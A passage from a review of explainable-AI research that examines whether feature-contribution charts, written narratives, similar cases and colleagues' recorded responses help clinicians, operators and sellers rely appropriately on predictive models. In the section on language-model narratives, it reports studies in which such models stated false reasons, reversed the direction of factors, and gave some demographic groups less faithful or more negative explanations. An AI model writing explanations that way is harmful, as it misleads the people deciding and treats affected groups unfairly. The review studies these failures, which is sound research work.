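The explanations also made the work slower. The median review took 66 minutes with them and 38 without. When participants had the AI's help from the start, scoring took 36 minutes with explanations and 18 without. Part of the extra time was because the study required participants to engage with the explanations, and they got faster with practice. They still liked the explanations and rated the AI's usefulness at 9.0 out of 10 with them and 7.4 without.

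### What reviews of many studies found

Results from larger collections of studies are just as mixed. *Explain To Decide* found that explanations improved the joint performance of people and AI in some experiments, occasionally beyond what either achieved alone. In others, explanations made no difference compared with showing people only the AI's output.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that objectively measured appropriate reliance and tried to improve it in various ways, including explanations. Seven studies reported a positive effect, five a negative one and six no clear effect. This count doesn't reflect the size of the studies or of their effects, and it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, let alone feature contributions. But if explanations reliably helped people tell right advice from wrong, the results would probably be less evenly split.

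Medical studies look more favourable, mainly because most measure clinicians' perceptions of explanations rather than whether their decisions improve. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical software, most of them with fewer than 25 clinicians. It classed clinicians' perceptions as positive in 20 and neutral in 11. Most of the evaluations relied on surveys, interviews or clinicians' spoken comments. Even a trial with 63 clinicians, which compared SHAP charts with and without added clinical wording, reported trust, satisfaction and acceptance of the advice.

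In the reviewed studies that examined decisions, users' favourable opinions of explanations were a poor indicator of whether the explanations improved those decisions. In a cardiology study, LIME explanations made clinicians more confident but did not change what they decided. In a neurology study, clinicians who found the explanations clearer tended to perform worse.

### When explanations help and when they harm

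Explanations can help if they let the user recognise that an answer is wrong. In an example from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, the AI mistakes churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Anyone who compares the photograph with the explanation can see the mistake and ignore the AI's recommendation. Such explanations lower *w*, the share of wrong answers that users follow.

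A contribution chart could do the same for the nurse in the case of the sick woman whose mistyped kidney result led to a predicted risk of 6%. If the chart shows that the kidney result lowered the risk, and the nurse knows that the woman's kidneys are failing, the nurse will suspect the record is wrong. Seeing only the 6% would give the nurse less reason to check it.

Some experimental evidence suggests that explanations help. Gambetti and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists worked with an accurate or an inaccurate AI, with or without heat maps from Integrated Gradients. The radiologists learned false lessons from the inaccurate AI, but less so with heat maps. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), non-experts checked 200 images of electronic products for defects, seeing either the AI's output alone or the output with explanations. With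 explanations, a larger share of the products they flagged were defective, and they were no slower, at about 4.5 seconds per image.

Harm is more likely when the model is wrong but its reasons look plausible. If the nurse has seen a patient struggling for breath and the model has no feature for breathing, the chart will not show that breathing was left out. It will show a normal blood result and no earlier admissions, both accurate, which may lead her to trust a low figure she would otherwise have doubted. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant selection in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' treatment decisions worse.

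Kraft and colleagues cite an experiment in which users often accepted wrong suggestions and the explanations that came with them, unless the interface made them stop and think first. Software design can therefore reduce this risk, but some of the benefit then comes from the pause rather than the explanation.

### Whether experts would benefit more

Defenders of explanations reply that most of these experiments tested the wrong people. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. A doctor can tell whether it makes sense that a kidney result lowered a patient's predicted risk, but a layperson can't. Kraft and colleagues recruited professionals partly for this reason, arguing that only experts can judge whether an AI's predictions are accurate. If explanations work by exposing mistakes that the user can recognise, tests on laypeople should understate the value of explanations.

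So far, the studies of professionals don't support this argument, although its reasoning is sound. Explanations did not significantly improve the sonographers' estimates, and the lung cancer specialists followed wrong advice more often than their less specialised colleagues did. The specialists also seemed to gain less from the tool. For predictions of how long patients would survive, Prelaj and colleagues estimated that it raised the chance of a correct answer by 14% for specialists and 61% for the others, although groups of ten are too small for firm conclusions about the difference. Both Nicolson and colleagues and Kraft and colleagues cite an X-ray study in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians but not experts. Experts may have less to gain because they already make fewer mistakes.

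However, some of these professionals were working in unfamiliar ways. Sonographers normally measure the fetal head instead of judging its age by eye, and none of the participants had used heat maps to analyse images before. Most of the studies lasted only a few sessions. Experts might learn when to distrust explanations if they used them for months, in a form that suited their normal reasoning.

Users might also stop looking at explanations once they trust a tool. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia, who thought explanations mattered most when a tool was new and less once they had learned to rely on it. The clinicians also saw alerts for which two methods listed different contributing factors, or the same factors in a different order. These differences did not worry them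 much as long as the alerts were accurate, and all the alerts in the examples were accurate.

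## Restating contributions in the user's own terms

Domain users often ask for familiar feature names, normal ranges, a plain sentence or a chance to ask a question, rather than a bare list of scores. Designers have tried all of these, and some replace the scores with similar past cases or with predictions for altered inputs. Users usually prefer these explanations to the original chart, but it is harder to show that the explanations help them understand the model better or make better decisions.

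### Grouping features under familiar names

Suppose a new version of the readmission model uses three kidney measurements instead of one, and for the 71-year-old man they contribute +7, +4 and −3 percentage points. An analyst can add these up and show the nurse one bar, "kidney function, +8". The contributions still add up to the gap between 15% and 38%, and the nurse doesn't need to know what each measurement means. But she can no longer see that one of them lowered the patient's predicted risk.

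Adding the contributions of the features in a group can give a different result from treating the group as one feature from the start. The two results agree if no interaction involves more than two features. But suppose three features add 12 points only when all three are present. Each gets 4, so the contributions of two of them add up to 8. Treating those two as one feature would split the 12 points equally between the group and the third feature, so the group would get 6.

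Darm and colleagues group features in their explanations for the ore-grinding machine. Twenty of the model's 22 features record how much ore passes through sieves of different sizes, and the text combines them into "coarser feed", which an operator understands immediately.

According to *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, hospital staff also prefer grouped features and whole-number percentages, and find decimals, negative values and outputs that don't add up to 100% confusing. Contributions fit these preferences badly. As shares of the 23-point gap, the man's four original contributions are 52%, 35%, 26% and −13%. Ignoring the signs gives 41%, 28%, 21% and 10%, but then living with his daughter looks like another reason to worry about him.

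Pixels have no familiar names, so a system that explains images has to supply the concepts itself. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes one that gives its reasons as text and marks the relevant regions of the skin. Dermatologists trusted this system more than a conventional AI and were significantly more confident in their diagnoses when using it. But confidence and trust can rise even when a diagnosis is wrong. A familiar name can also mislead users if the model's concept includes something else, as the "sports" concept might include information about gender.

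### Adding normal ranges and other context

Clinicians interviewed by Haas and colleagues asked for normal ranges, which are easy to add to a SHAP chart but can make a contribution look wrong. The heart failure patient's creatinine of 1.3 was above the normal range but below her clinic's average of 1.6. If the model adds 10 points of risk for each unit of creatinine, her result contributes 10 × (1.3 − 1.6) = −3 points. The chart would have to show the clinic average as well to explain why an above-normal result has a negative contribution.

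The analyst could instead count from the upper limit of normal, which gives 10 × (1.3 − 1.2) = +1, the sign the doctor expects. But if the analyst does this for every blood value, the chart will show why the patient differs from a healthy person, which is less useful for deciding which of the clinic's patients to see first.

In *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022) tested a broader kind of context on 80 people with no expertise in machine learning or insurance. The participants used an interface that explained the price of a car insurance policy. Some versions also included instructions for reading the explanation, reasons an insurer might care about each feature, and outside factors that affected the price. For example, participants could learn that the insurer asks for a phone number but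 the model doesn't use it. This information made participants significantly more satisfied. Their understanding also improved, but this fell just short of statistical significance.

### Adding a clinical explanation

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, reports a trial of how doctors respond when a SHAP chart comes with a clinical explanation. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing a model's advice, which came as a result only, a result with SHAP, or a result with SHAP and a clinical explanation. The researchers varied the order of the formats.

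| Average score (higher is more favourable) | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability, out of 100 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |
| Trust | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Acceptance (weight of advice) | About 0.5 | About 0.6 | About 0.7 |

The clinical explanation did best on every measure. The extra material did not seem to burden clinicians, since about the same number called the system unnecessarily complex. Senior doctors on the hospital faculty changed most. With the result alone, their average weight of advice was 0.34, well below the residents' 0.51, but with the clinical explanation both groups reached 0.73. Doctors in surgical departments changed much less, from 0.48 to 0.58, and that change could easily be due to chance.

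The trial's third format has a weakness: it adds medical content as well as clearer wording. A note that a patient is anaemic and faces an operation with heavy bleeding would be a reason to order blood even without a model. To separate the two effects, researchers would need one format that only restates the contributions in plain words and another that gives the medical note without SHAP. Without these, the trial can't show whether the chart added anything to the effect of the clinical explanation.

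Users can also accept advice that is wrong. If a surgeon plans to order two units of blood and the model recommends four, weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on the model's recommendation would raise the order to 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 units. The clinical explanation, which has the highest weight, would help most if the patient needs four units and do the most harm if she needs two.

### Putting the recommendation first

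Plant operators may want less explanation than researchers expect. Darm and colleagues had GPT-5 write up the contributions for the ore-grinding machine and showed the texts to two process engineers and a specialist in such machines. The three experts consistently skipped the detailed breakdown and looked for the recommendation. One, who had no background in SHAP, wrote that the section on what the values meant "isn't clear to me".

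The researchers then removed the raw SHAP values, put a one-sentence summary at the top and simplified the numbers. "166.8 bar" became "165 bar", and speeds became percentages such as "73% of max speed". In the new summary for the case where the recommended pressure fell from 125 to 122 bar, the system "recommends backing off both pressure and roll speed" because the operator wants lower throughput and a slightly coarser product. The contributions follow in words. For example, the coarser product "alone explains about 3.5 bar" of the reduction.

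This order seems sensible for someone who has to set a machine, and the breakdown is still there for anyone who doubts the recommendation. The rounding needs some care, though, because rounding to the nearest 5 bar would make a change from 125 to 122 appear as 125 to 120.

The three experts found the texts helpful and accurate, but they gave their feedback informally. Comments from three people can reveal a confusing section, but they can't show that operators make better decisions with the new text. Darm and colleagues, who presented the work in July 2026, still plan a formal user study.

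### Having a language model write the explanation

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, describe the usual way to turn contributions into prose. They give a language model five things:

1. Background on the data and the decision.
2. A description of what SHAP values mean.
3. The person's features, next to the averages for people who were accepted, with the predicted probability and the threshold for refusal.
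4. The three features with the largest contributions.
5. Instructions on what to write and in what style.

In one example, a bank refuses a loan because the model predicts a 70% likelihood of credit risk. The applicant is told that 48 months is much longer than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants, and that the credit history counted in the applicant's favour. This is far easier to read than a SHAP value of +0.135. But limiting the text to the top three features can distort the explanation. For the man of 71, these would be earlier admissions, the kidney result and age, which together add 26 points to a baseline of 15%. The text would then account for a risk of 41% instead of the predicted 38%, and would leave out his daughter, the only factor that lowered the risk.

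People tend to like written explanations of feature contributions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports written from SHAP scores increased their trust in a model that detects irregular heartbeats, and nine would have been comfortable using the model as a diagnostic aid. *NEURON* (2026) compared clinical narratives with raw SHAP output on criteria meant to reflect what people need from an explanation. The narratives scored 0.81 and the raw output 0.56, and the gap was widest on how well the explanation helped people make sense of the prediction (0.79 against 0.27). The narratives also mentioned 94% of the model's drivers, weighted by SHAP value.

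The preference may have more to do with the text format than with the explanation's content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested explanations on members of the public and medical students, who reported understanding and trusting occlusion scores more than SHAP values. But when the researchers took format into account, the only difference left was between occlusion scores written as text and SHAP values drawn as a chart.

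### Reasons that the scores do not contain

A contribution measures how much a feature moved the output, but doesn't explain why. Given a contribution of −3 for a man living with his daughter, a language model may write that she can remind him to take his medicine. That may be true, but nothing in the score supports it, and the readmission model has no feature for medicine. The ore-grinding text also gives a reason, that the machine "does not need to crush as hard". The researchers had put knowledge of the machine's physics into the prompt, so this reason had a source other than the SHAP values.

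Language models can also get the direction of a contribution wrong. They could easily do so with the pneumonia model, which lowers the predicted risk for patients with asthma, because almost any medical text describes asthma as a danger. A language model that followed general knowledge instead of the score would say that asthma raised the risk.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, checked a language model's text about a loan applicant and found that it described three of the four main factors as increasing the risk when the scores showed them reducing it. This happened even though they had taken the usual precautions. The prompt gave the model the four factors with their signs and told it to write two or three sentences without numbers, and the software always chose the most probable next word.

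The language model, Phi-2, has only 2.7 billion parameters and is far weaker than current ones, and a single case can't show how often this happens. The scores suggest one reason it might happen. Income's contribution had its more common sign for only 53% of applicants. High and low incomes should push the prediction in opposite directions, so this isn't necessarily a fault in the credit model. But a language model that relies on a stock phrase about income will often be wrong.

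Larger models also produce plausible but false statements. Van den Bulck and colleagues found them when testing five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets about credit, employment and education. Certain feature values triggered the false statements, and social groups in which those values were more common received less faithful explanations. Using a more faithful language model removed this difference.

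The researchers also tested whether attributes such as sex, age or race, which the prediction models never used, affected the explanations. They gave the language models each person's true attribute, withheld it, or swapped it for another, while keeping every other feature the same. When given the attribute, the language models explained less to some groups or described them more negatively. These were groups that have historically faced discrimination or that stereotypes associate with worse outcomes. An applicant who wanted to contest a refusal could therefore get a worse explanation because of her sex, even though the prediction model did not use it. Withholding the attribute mostly solved this problem but did not stop the false statements.

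Pratama and Tseng conclude that developers must check the text after the language model has written it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a method in which a second language model extracts each feature's apparent rank, direction and value from the text. The software compares these with the SHAP table and lists the mismatches, and a further step turns the list into corrections for the first model. If the text said that living with his daughter raised the man's risk, the check would report a sign error.

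Such a check is worth having, and it takes little effort compared with the harm a wrong explanation of a refused loan could do. But it covers only what the SHAP table contains. The sentence about the daughter and the medicine would pass if it gave the right direction, even if the reason it gave was wrong, because the table doesn't record reasons.

### Whether fluent text raises over-reliance

Even a text without errors could persuade people to follow a wrong prediction. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

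The members of the public each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Three of the four groups also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. The table shows how much the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

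| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation looks best overall only because the AI was right five times out of six. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right half the time, its help would lower their accuracy by 3.9 points with the written explanation and by 3.0 points with the prediction alone. The two formats would affect accuracy equally if the AI were right about 58% of the time. Xu and colleagues found that the extra harm from the written explanation when the AI was wrong was statistically significant, but the overall differences between the formats were not.

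The texts rarely contained invented symptoms. More often, they applied a real criterion to a feature that was unclear in the photograph, for instance by stating that the two halves of a harmless mole did not match. Participants trusted the texts more than heat maps or similar images when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. This may be because laypeople find it hard to check a vague statement against a photograph.

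The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph, and without help their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by 25.8 percentage points when they saw only its prediction and by 17.7 points when they also saw a written explanation, though the gap between the two gains could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that medical expertise protects people from bad advice, but the physicians' unaided accuracy was already so low that it could not fall much further.

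A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence that expertise is protective, since more of the students than the physicians were right only when the AI was right. But the protection seemed weaker when physicians saw the AI's answer before forming their own. With written explanations, seeing the AI's answer first raised the share of physicians who were never right when the AI was wrong. The increase was 19 percentage points. The written explanations did have one benefit for the physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without the AI (a correlation of 0.49 instead of 0.08).

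### A more favourable result in radiology

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that text helped experts. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

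Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Part of the gain may come from better answers, because asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also raised its own accuracy to 80%, from 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this comparison also removes the cases where AI support made the most difference.

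Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helps radiologists notice the AI's mistakes. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong advice in 63% to 80% of cases with the list, 30% with the reasoning, and 25% to 31% with the plain diagnosis. The reasoning did not make them better at rejecting wrong answers than the plain diagnosis did, but it didn't make them noticeably worse either, which is encouraging after the results with the public.

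Neither experiment tested text written from feature contributions. GPT-4V justified another model's prediction in the skin study, and GPT-4 explained its own diagnosis in the radiology study. A text that follows SHAP scores and has passed a check might be less misleading, because the writer has less freedom. But if the prediction is wrong, even a perfectly faithful text will still give fluent reasons for it.

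### Letting users ask follow-up questions

A single text can't cover everything the nurse wants to know. In a dialogue, she could ask what the woman's 42% risk would be without the earlier admission. A language model that has only the list of contributions might subtract the admission's 17 points and answer 25%, but the readmission model predicts 18%. The software therefore needs to rerun the readmission model for such questions, and to tell the nurse when an answer comes from the language model's general knowledge instead.

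Bove and colleagues tested a simpler form of interaction in their insurance interface. Some participants could rearrange the features and see how the price would change if one of them had a different value. These participants were more satisfied but showed no clear gain in understanding, and combining the interaction with the added context brought no further benefit. The researchers cite another experiment in which an interactive interface did improve lay users' understanding, but took more time.

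Clicking through prepared examples is easier than asking questions, because the designer has already chosen what the user should see. In a dialogue, a nurse has to realise that something is missing before she can ask about it. If she thinks the +17 already shows what would happen without the admission, she has no reason to ask.

### Replacing the scores with "what if" changes

Instead of waiting for the question, a display can show the predictions for a few altered records from the start. For the same woman, these would be:

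| Change to her record | New predicted risk | Fall in points | Contribution of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier admission | 18% | 24 | 17 |
| Healthy kidneys | 22% | 20 | 13 |
| Not living alone | 40% | 2 | 2 |

As with occlusion, the first two falls each include the whole interaction. The nurse can read these predictions literally, as statements about the model, without knowing what a baseline is.

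They are less useful as a guide to action. Nobody can undo an earlier admission, so the row with the largest change in the table is one she can't act on. A display could leave out impossible changes, but then it would hide the feature that matters most to this prediction. Even the feasible changes are only changes to a record, and her real risk may not change by the same amount. Arranging for someone to live with the woman might lower it by more than 2 points, or not at all. The haemoglobin scenario in the heart failure interviews could mislead in the same way.

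### Replacing the scores with similar cases

People can also judge a prediction by comparing the case with others. In the house-value experiment, participants predicted the model's output better after seeing similar houses than after seeing feature importance. But the most similar cases are not always the most useful. If a model misclassifies a badly written 3 as an 8, the most similar 8s may be just as badly written, which makes the mistake look reasonable.

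Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, therefore choose typical examples of the predicted class. Their method first builds a prototype of each class by taking the median value of every pixel. It uses LIME and a global measure of feature importance to find the regions that matter for the class, and then scores each training image *N* by its difference from the prototype *P* in those regions:

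$$L=\rho\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl\lVert M^i\odot(N-P)\bigr\rVert^2$$

Each *M*ⁱ is a mask that keeps one important region and blanks out the rest, *k* is the number of masks, and ρ is a weight, set to 1. The user sees the three images with the lowest scores. The method still relies partly on feature contributions, but the user never has to read them.

Ford and Keane tested this on 98 English speakers, using handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Half of the model's 36 predictions were wrong. On a five-point scale, participants rated the wrong predictions as less correct with typical examples (2.49) than with ordinary nearest neighbours (2.83). Their ratings of correct predictions were almost the same, at 4.33 and 4.35. So the typical examples helped people notice wrong predictions without making them doubt the correct ones, as appropriate reliance requires.

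The experiment did not compare examples with no examples or with a contribution chart, so it can't show that examples are better than either. In the skin study, similar images helped the public slightly more than heat maps when the AI was right and harmed them slightly more when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues still suggest similar images for the public because the images encourage people to compare instead of passively accepting an answer. But the images always had the diagnosis the AI predicted, so people had no other diagnosis to compare it with. Also showing the closest images from the rival diagnosis might work better, but this would need to be tested.

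Digits and moles also have the advantage that people can compare them by eye. For the man of 71, the software would have to decide whether he is more similar to a patient of the same age with healthy kidneys or to a younger one with the same kidney result. If it weights the features by their importance to the model, the patients it selects will reflect how the model scores him, including its mistakes. If it doesn't, they may have little to do with the 38%. The nurse might learn that seven of the 20 most similar patients came back within 30 days, which is easier to grasp than a list of contributions. To interpret that number, she would also need to know which of the 20 someone had phoned.

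## Showing users how other people responded

A nurse who learns that seven of the 20 most similar patients came back to hospital still doesn't know what the staff did for them, because the readmission model doesn't cover what happens after a prediction. A user response is anything a person does with an output or says about it, such as accepting, overriding, rating or commenting on it. Some designers propose showing earlier responses next to the prediction. *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) calls this social transparency, a term from research on online collaboration. In its version, users see who acted on the system's past outputs, what they did, when and why.

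### Three kinds of response

A system can show responses from three groups of people:

| What the user sees | Whose response it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What people did with the model's earlier outputs | Other users | Whether colleagues accepted a recommended price |
| The ratings or labels from which the model learned | People who supplied the training data | How similar viewers rated a film |
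| How people reacted to the outputs or to decisions based on them | The people on the receiving end | Whether the client bought at that price |

A seller may accept the software's price and then lose the sale because the client rejects it, so a display that shows only "accepted" is ambiguous.

Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) gave an early example of showing users other people's ratings in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*. They worked with MovieLens, a website that predicts how much a user will like a film from the ratings of "neighbours", other users with similar tastes. One of their displays was a histogram of the neighbours' ratings, which can reveal disagreement that the prediction hides. The average is three stars whether 30 neighbours all gave a film three or 15 gave it one and 15 gave it five, but in the second case the user has good reason to find out what the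 film is like before buying a ticket.

Software that detects abusive comments learns from comments that several people have labelled, but developers usually keep only the majority's label. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset of 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). When the ratings were reduced to toxic or not toxic, raters disagreed 35.9% of the time. An ordinary model would turn this disagreement into a single answer, and a contribution chart would show which words led to that answer but not who would have objected to it.

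Jury learning instead trains a model to predict how each of the 17,280 raters would rate a new comment. The person running the system chooses the make-up of a jury, for instance six women and six men. The software draws many juries with that make-up, averages the predicted ratings within each one, and takes the median jury's result as the verdict. The screen shows each juror's predicted vote, how often other juries of the same make-up reached a different verdict, and the smallest change in make-up that would reverse the verdict.

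Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries for this task. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the juries implied by the dataset. Using the moderators' juries changed 14% of the classifications, so the choice of whose labels a model follows affects its output. This doesn't show that the new classifications were better, since people disagree about what "better" would mean here.

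The votes are also predictions, and a user who reads that eight of 12 jurors found a comment toxic could easily think that 12 people had read it. On the scale from 0 to 4, the predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one answer for everybody. Users can check a juror by opening a page with that person's real ratings of other comments and the model's error rate for that person.

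Showing users other people's labels is useful only if the labels are matters of opinion. The sleep scorers in the arousal study barely agreed, so a doctor using a model trained on one clinic's marks might well want to see how other scorers would have marked the same night. The readmission model was trained on records of who came back within 30 days, so there is little disagreement to show.

Systems that show how people affected by a decision reacted are harder to find. Ehsan and colleagues' design does this in a simple way by recording whether each client bought. They also suggest that where no human makes the decision, a system could show the circumstances of the people it affects, but they did not build or test this. In the hospital, a system might record that a patient welcomed the nurse's call, or that he told her his daughter was already checking on him every day.

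### From a colleague's decision to a display

Suppose the hospital decides to show nurses what their colleagues did. The software would need to work roughly like this:

1. Whenever a nurse phones a patient or takes one off the call list, it stores her decision, her role, the date and her reason.
2. For a new patient, it searches the store for similar patients with similar predictions.
3. It counts the decisions and groups the reasons.
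4. It shows the counts beside the new prediction, with a few individual entries underneath.
5. The nurse reads them and decides what they imply for her patient.

For the 71-year-old man with a predicted risk of 38%, the summary might read: "12 similar patients. Colleagues accepted the prediction for 7 and overrode it for 5, in 4 cases because the patient had home care." Below it would be entries such as these, which are invented like the counts:

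| Who | When | What | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge nurse | Last week | Overrode: did not phone | Home care visits start tomorrow |
| Ward sister | Last month | Accepted: phoned on day 2 | Two admissions this year, unsure about his tablets |
| Discharge nurse | Two months ago | Overrode: did not phone | Moving to his son's, another hospital will follow up |

The most useful thing the nurse can learn from this is to ask whether the man has home care. The model has no feature for home care, so it could not appear in his list of contributions. If he has it, she may decide that someone else needs the call more.

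She would be wrong to conclude that the model fails five times out of 12. Given the data the model had, the four patients with home care may have had a risk of about 38%. Twelve cases are also so few that, even if they were a random sample, the true rate at which colleagues override such predictions could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 72%.

Recording is the least attractive step of the process, because one nurse does the typing and another gets the benefit. A designer of cancer software told Ehsan and colleagues that it was "a really hard sell" to get oncologists to give feedback to a system, because they are short of time. A menu of reasons would be quicker to use than free text and easier to count, but the reason about the son would probably be recorded only as "other".

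Searching for similar patients, like showing similar cases in place of scores, requires someone to define "similar". Old entries are a further problem because the model may have changed since colleagues responded to it. Ehsan and colleagues therefore advise designers to mark entries that predate an update. They also suggest letting users filter the cases or define similarity themselves.

Readers may also draw conclusions about their colleagues rather than the patient. A new nurse who sees seven acceptances out of 12 could conclude that accepting is normal on this ward. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) proposes using such norms deliberately to make people more willing to take AI advice when they use it too little. This could help, but a norm of accepting could also lead people to accept the model's wrong predictions.

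### The pricing study

Ehsan and colleagues developed their idea in four workshops with 21 potential users from eight technology companies. The participants sketched what they would want to know about other users of an AI system in sales, hiring, healthcare or cybersecurity. Their suggestions converged on four items, which they called the "4W": who did what with the system, when, and why.

The researchers then turned the sales sketch into a mock-up and showed it to 29 people who used, designed or developed AI systems. Most did not work in sales. Each played a seller who had to offer a client a price for a piece of software. The interviewer revealed the screen one block at a time, because pilot runs had shown that the full screen was overwhelming:

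- The AI recommended $100 and listed the features behind this figure, such as the cost price and the sales quota. The participant named a price and a level of confidence.
- A summary showed how many colleagues had received the recommendation in the past and how many had sold at the recommended price.
- Three entries described what individual colleagues had done, whether the client bought, and why the colleague had followed or rejected the AI. In one of them, a director had sold below cost to keep a customer. Another comment mentioned the Covid-19 pandemic.
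- The participant then named a final price and level of confidence.

| | With the AI's price and explanation | After seeing colleagues' responses |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | $110.70 | $73.80 |
| Spread of prices (standard deviation) | $57.20 | $15.80 |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Twenty-six of the 29 lowered their price and 24 became more confident. The responses clearly influenced people, whereas the feature list had not moved them in any consistent direction. But there was no real client and no correct price, so nobody can say whether $73.80 was a better offer. The researchers had also written the colleagues' comments, and different comments might have raised the price. The narrower spread could mean that participants had all learned the same useful facts, or had just copied the same three people. Ehsan and colleagues do not present these figures as a measure of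 benefit and describe the study as a first step in developing the idea.

The interviews are more informative about what people would use the responses for. Ehsan and colleagues sort the uses into three levels of context:

| Level | What the mock-up showed | What participants got from it |
|---|---|---|
| Technological | How colleagues had treated the AI's past prices, and whether the sales succeeded | A sense of how far to trust the AI |
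| Decision-making | The circumstances behind particular deals | Facts missing from the model, and deals to compare with their own |
| Organisational | What a director was willing to do | What the company allows and values, and whom to ask |

At the technological level, many participants adjusted their trust in the AI after seeing that colleagues had not always followed it. Some became more confident in their own decision and trusted the AI less. Others extended their trust in a colleague to the AI, reasoning that if someone they respect uses it, it is probably all right. These are very different grounds for trust, since the colleague may not know any better than the participant when the system fails.

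At the decision-making level, participants talked about what the researchers call crew knowledge, the informal know-how a team builds up but rarely writes down, such as the quirks of a particular client. One senior seller disliked a real pricing tool because it gave a confidence level and "gibberish that the engineers will understand". He could use it only because other sellers had told him the background. Participants also found it easier to reject the AI's advice if someone else had already done so. A security analyst said that people are afraid of making a mistake alone, and that having even one colleague who made a similar choice "distributes the risk".

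The organisational level has the least to do with the model. Participants learned from the director's discount that selling below cost was allowed and that the company valued long-term customers. Some would have contacted the colleagues named on the screen to learn more. A record of who decided what could also help with audits, though one participant warned that some employers would use it for surveillance.

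When asked which of the four items mattered most, participants ranked "what" and "why" almost equally, with average ranks of 1.90 and 1.97. "Who" and "when" were well behind, at 3.03 and 3.10. A hospital worried about privacy could therefore leave out names and still keep what people valued most. Participants from healthcare and government were more uneasy about names and photographs than the salespeople were.

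Participants in other fields said they already did something similar by hand. One cybersecurity team kept a timeline of false alarms, and a designer compared the colleagues' comments to a tumour board, a meeting where cancer specialists discuss difficult cases.

### Twelve system administrators and a firewall

*Social Transparency in Network Monitoring and Security Systems* (Soroko, Savino and colleagues, 2023) describes a later test, also in cybersecurity, with 12 system administrators, specialists who keep an organisation's computers and networks running. They had 11.6 years of experience on average, but ten had never used an AI-based system like the one tested. They looked at a mock-up of an AI firewall that had detected a new connection between a web server and an unknown device and recommended allowing the connection. Everyone saw one version with the AI's justification alone and another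 that added comments from fictional colleagues who had received the same recommendation.

| | Justification only | With colleagues' comments |
|---|---|---|
| Would follow the AI's advice | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Trusted the output | 6 yes, 3 no, 3 not sure | 7 yes, 5 no, 0 not sure |
| Average confidence in the decision, out of 5 | 2.83 | 3.58 |

The comments helped the administrators decide whether to trust the AI's output, and the number who distrusted it rose along with the number who trusted it. The increase in confidence was statistically significant. Colleagues' responses moved people towards the AI's advice here, but away from its figure in the sales study. The direction probably depends on what the colleagues did and wrote, not on the format.

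Soroko and colleagues did not examine whether the firewall's advice was correct, so the four extra people who followed it may have been right or may have let in an intruder. One participant said the comments made him stop and think, and he would otherwise have just allowed the connection. Another feared that people would see a colleague's "allow" and stop looking closely.

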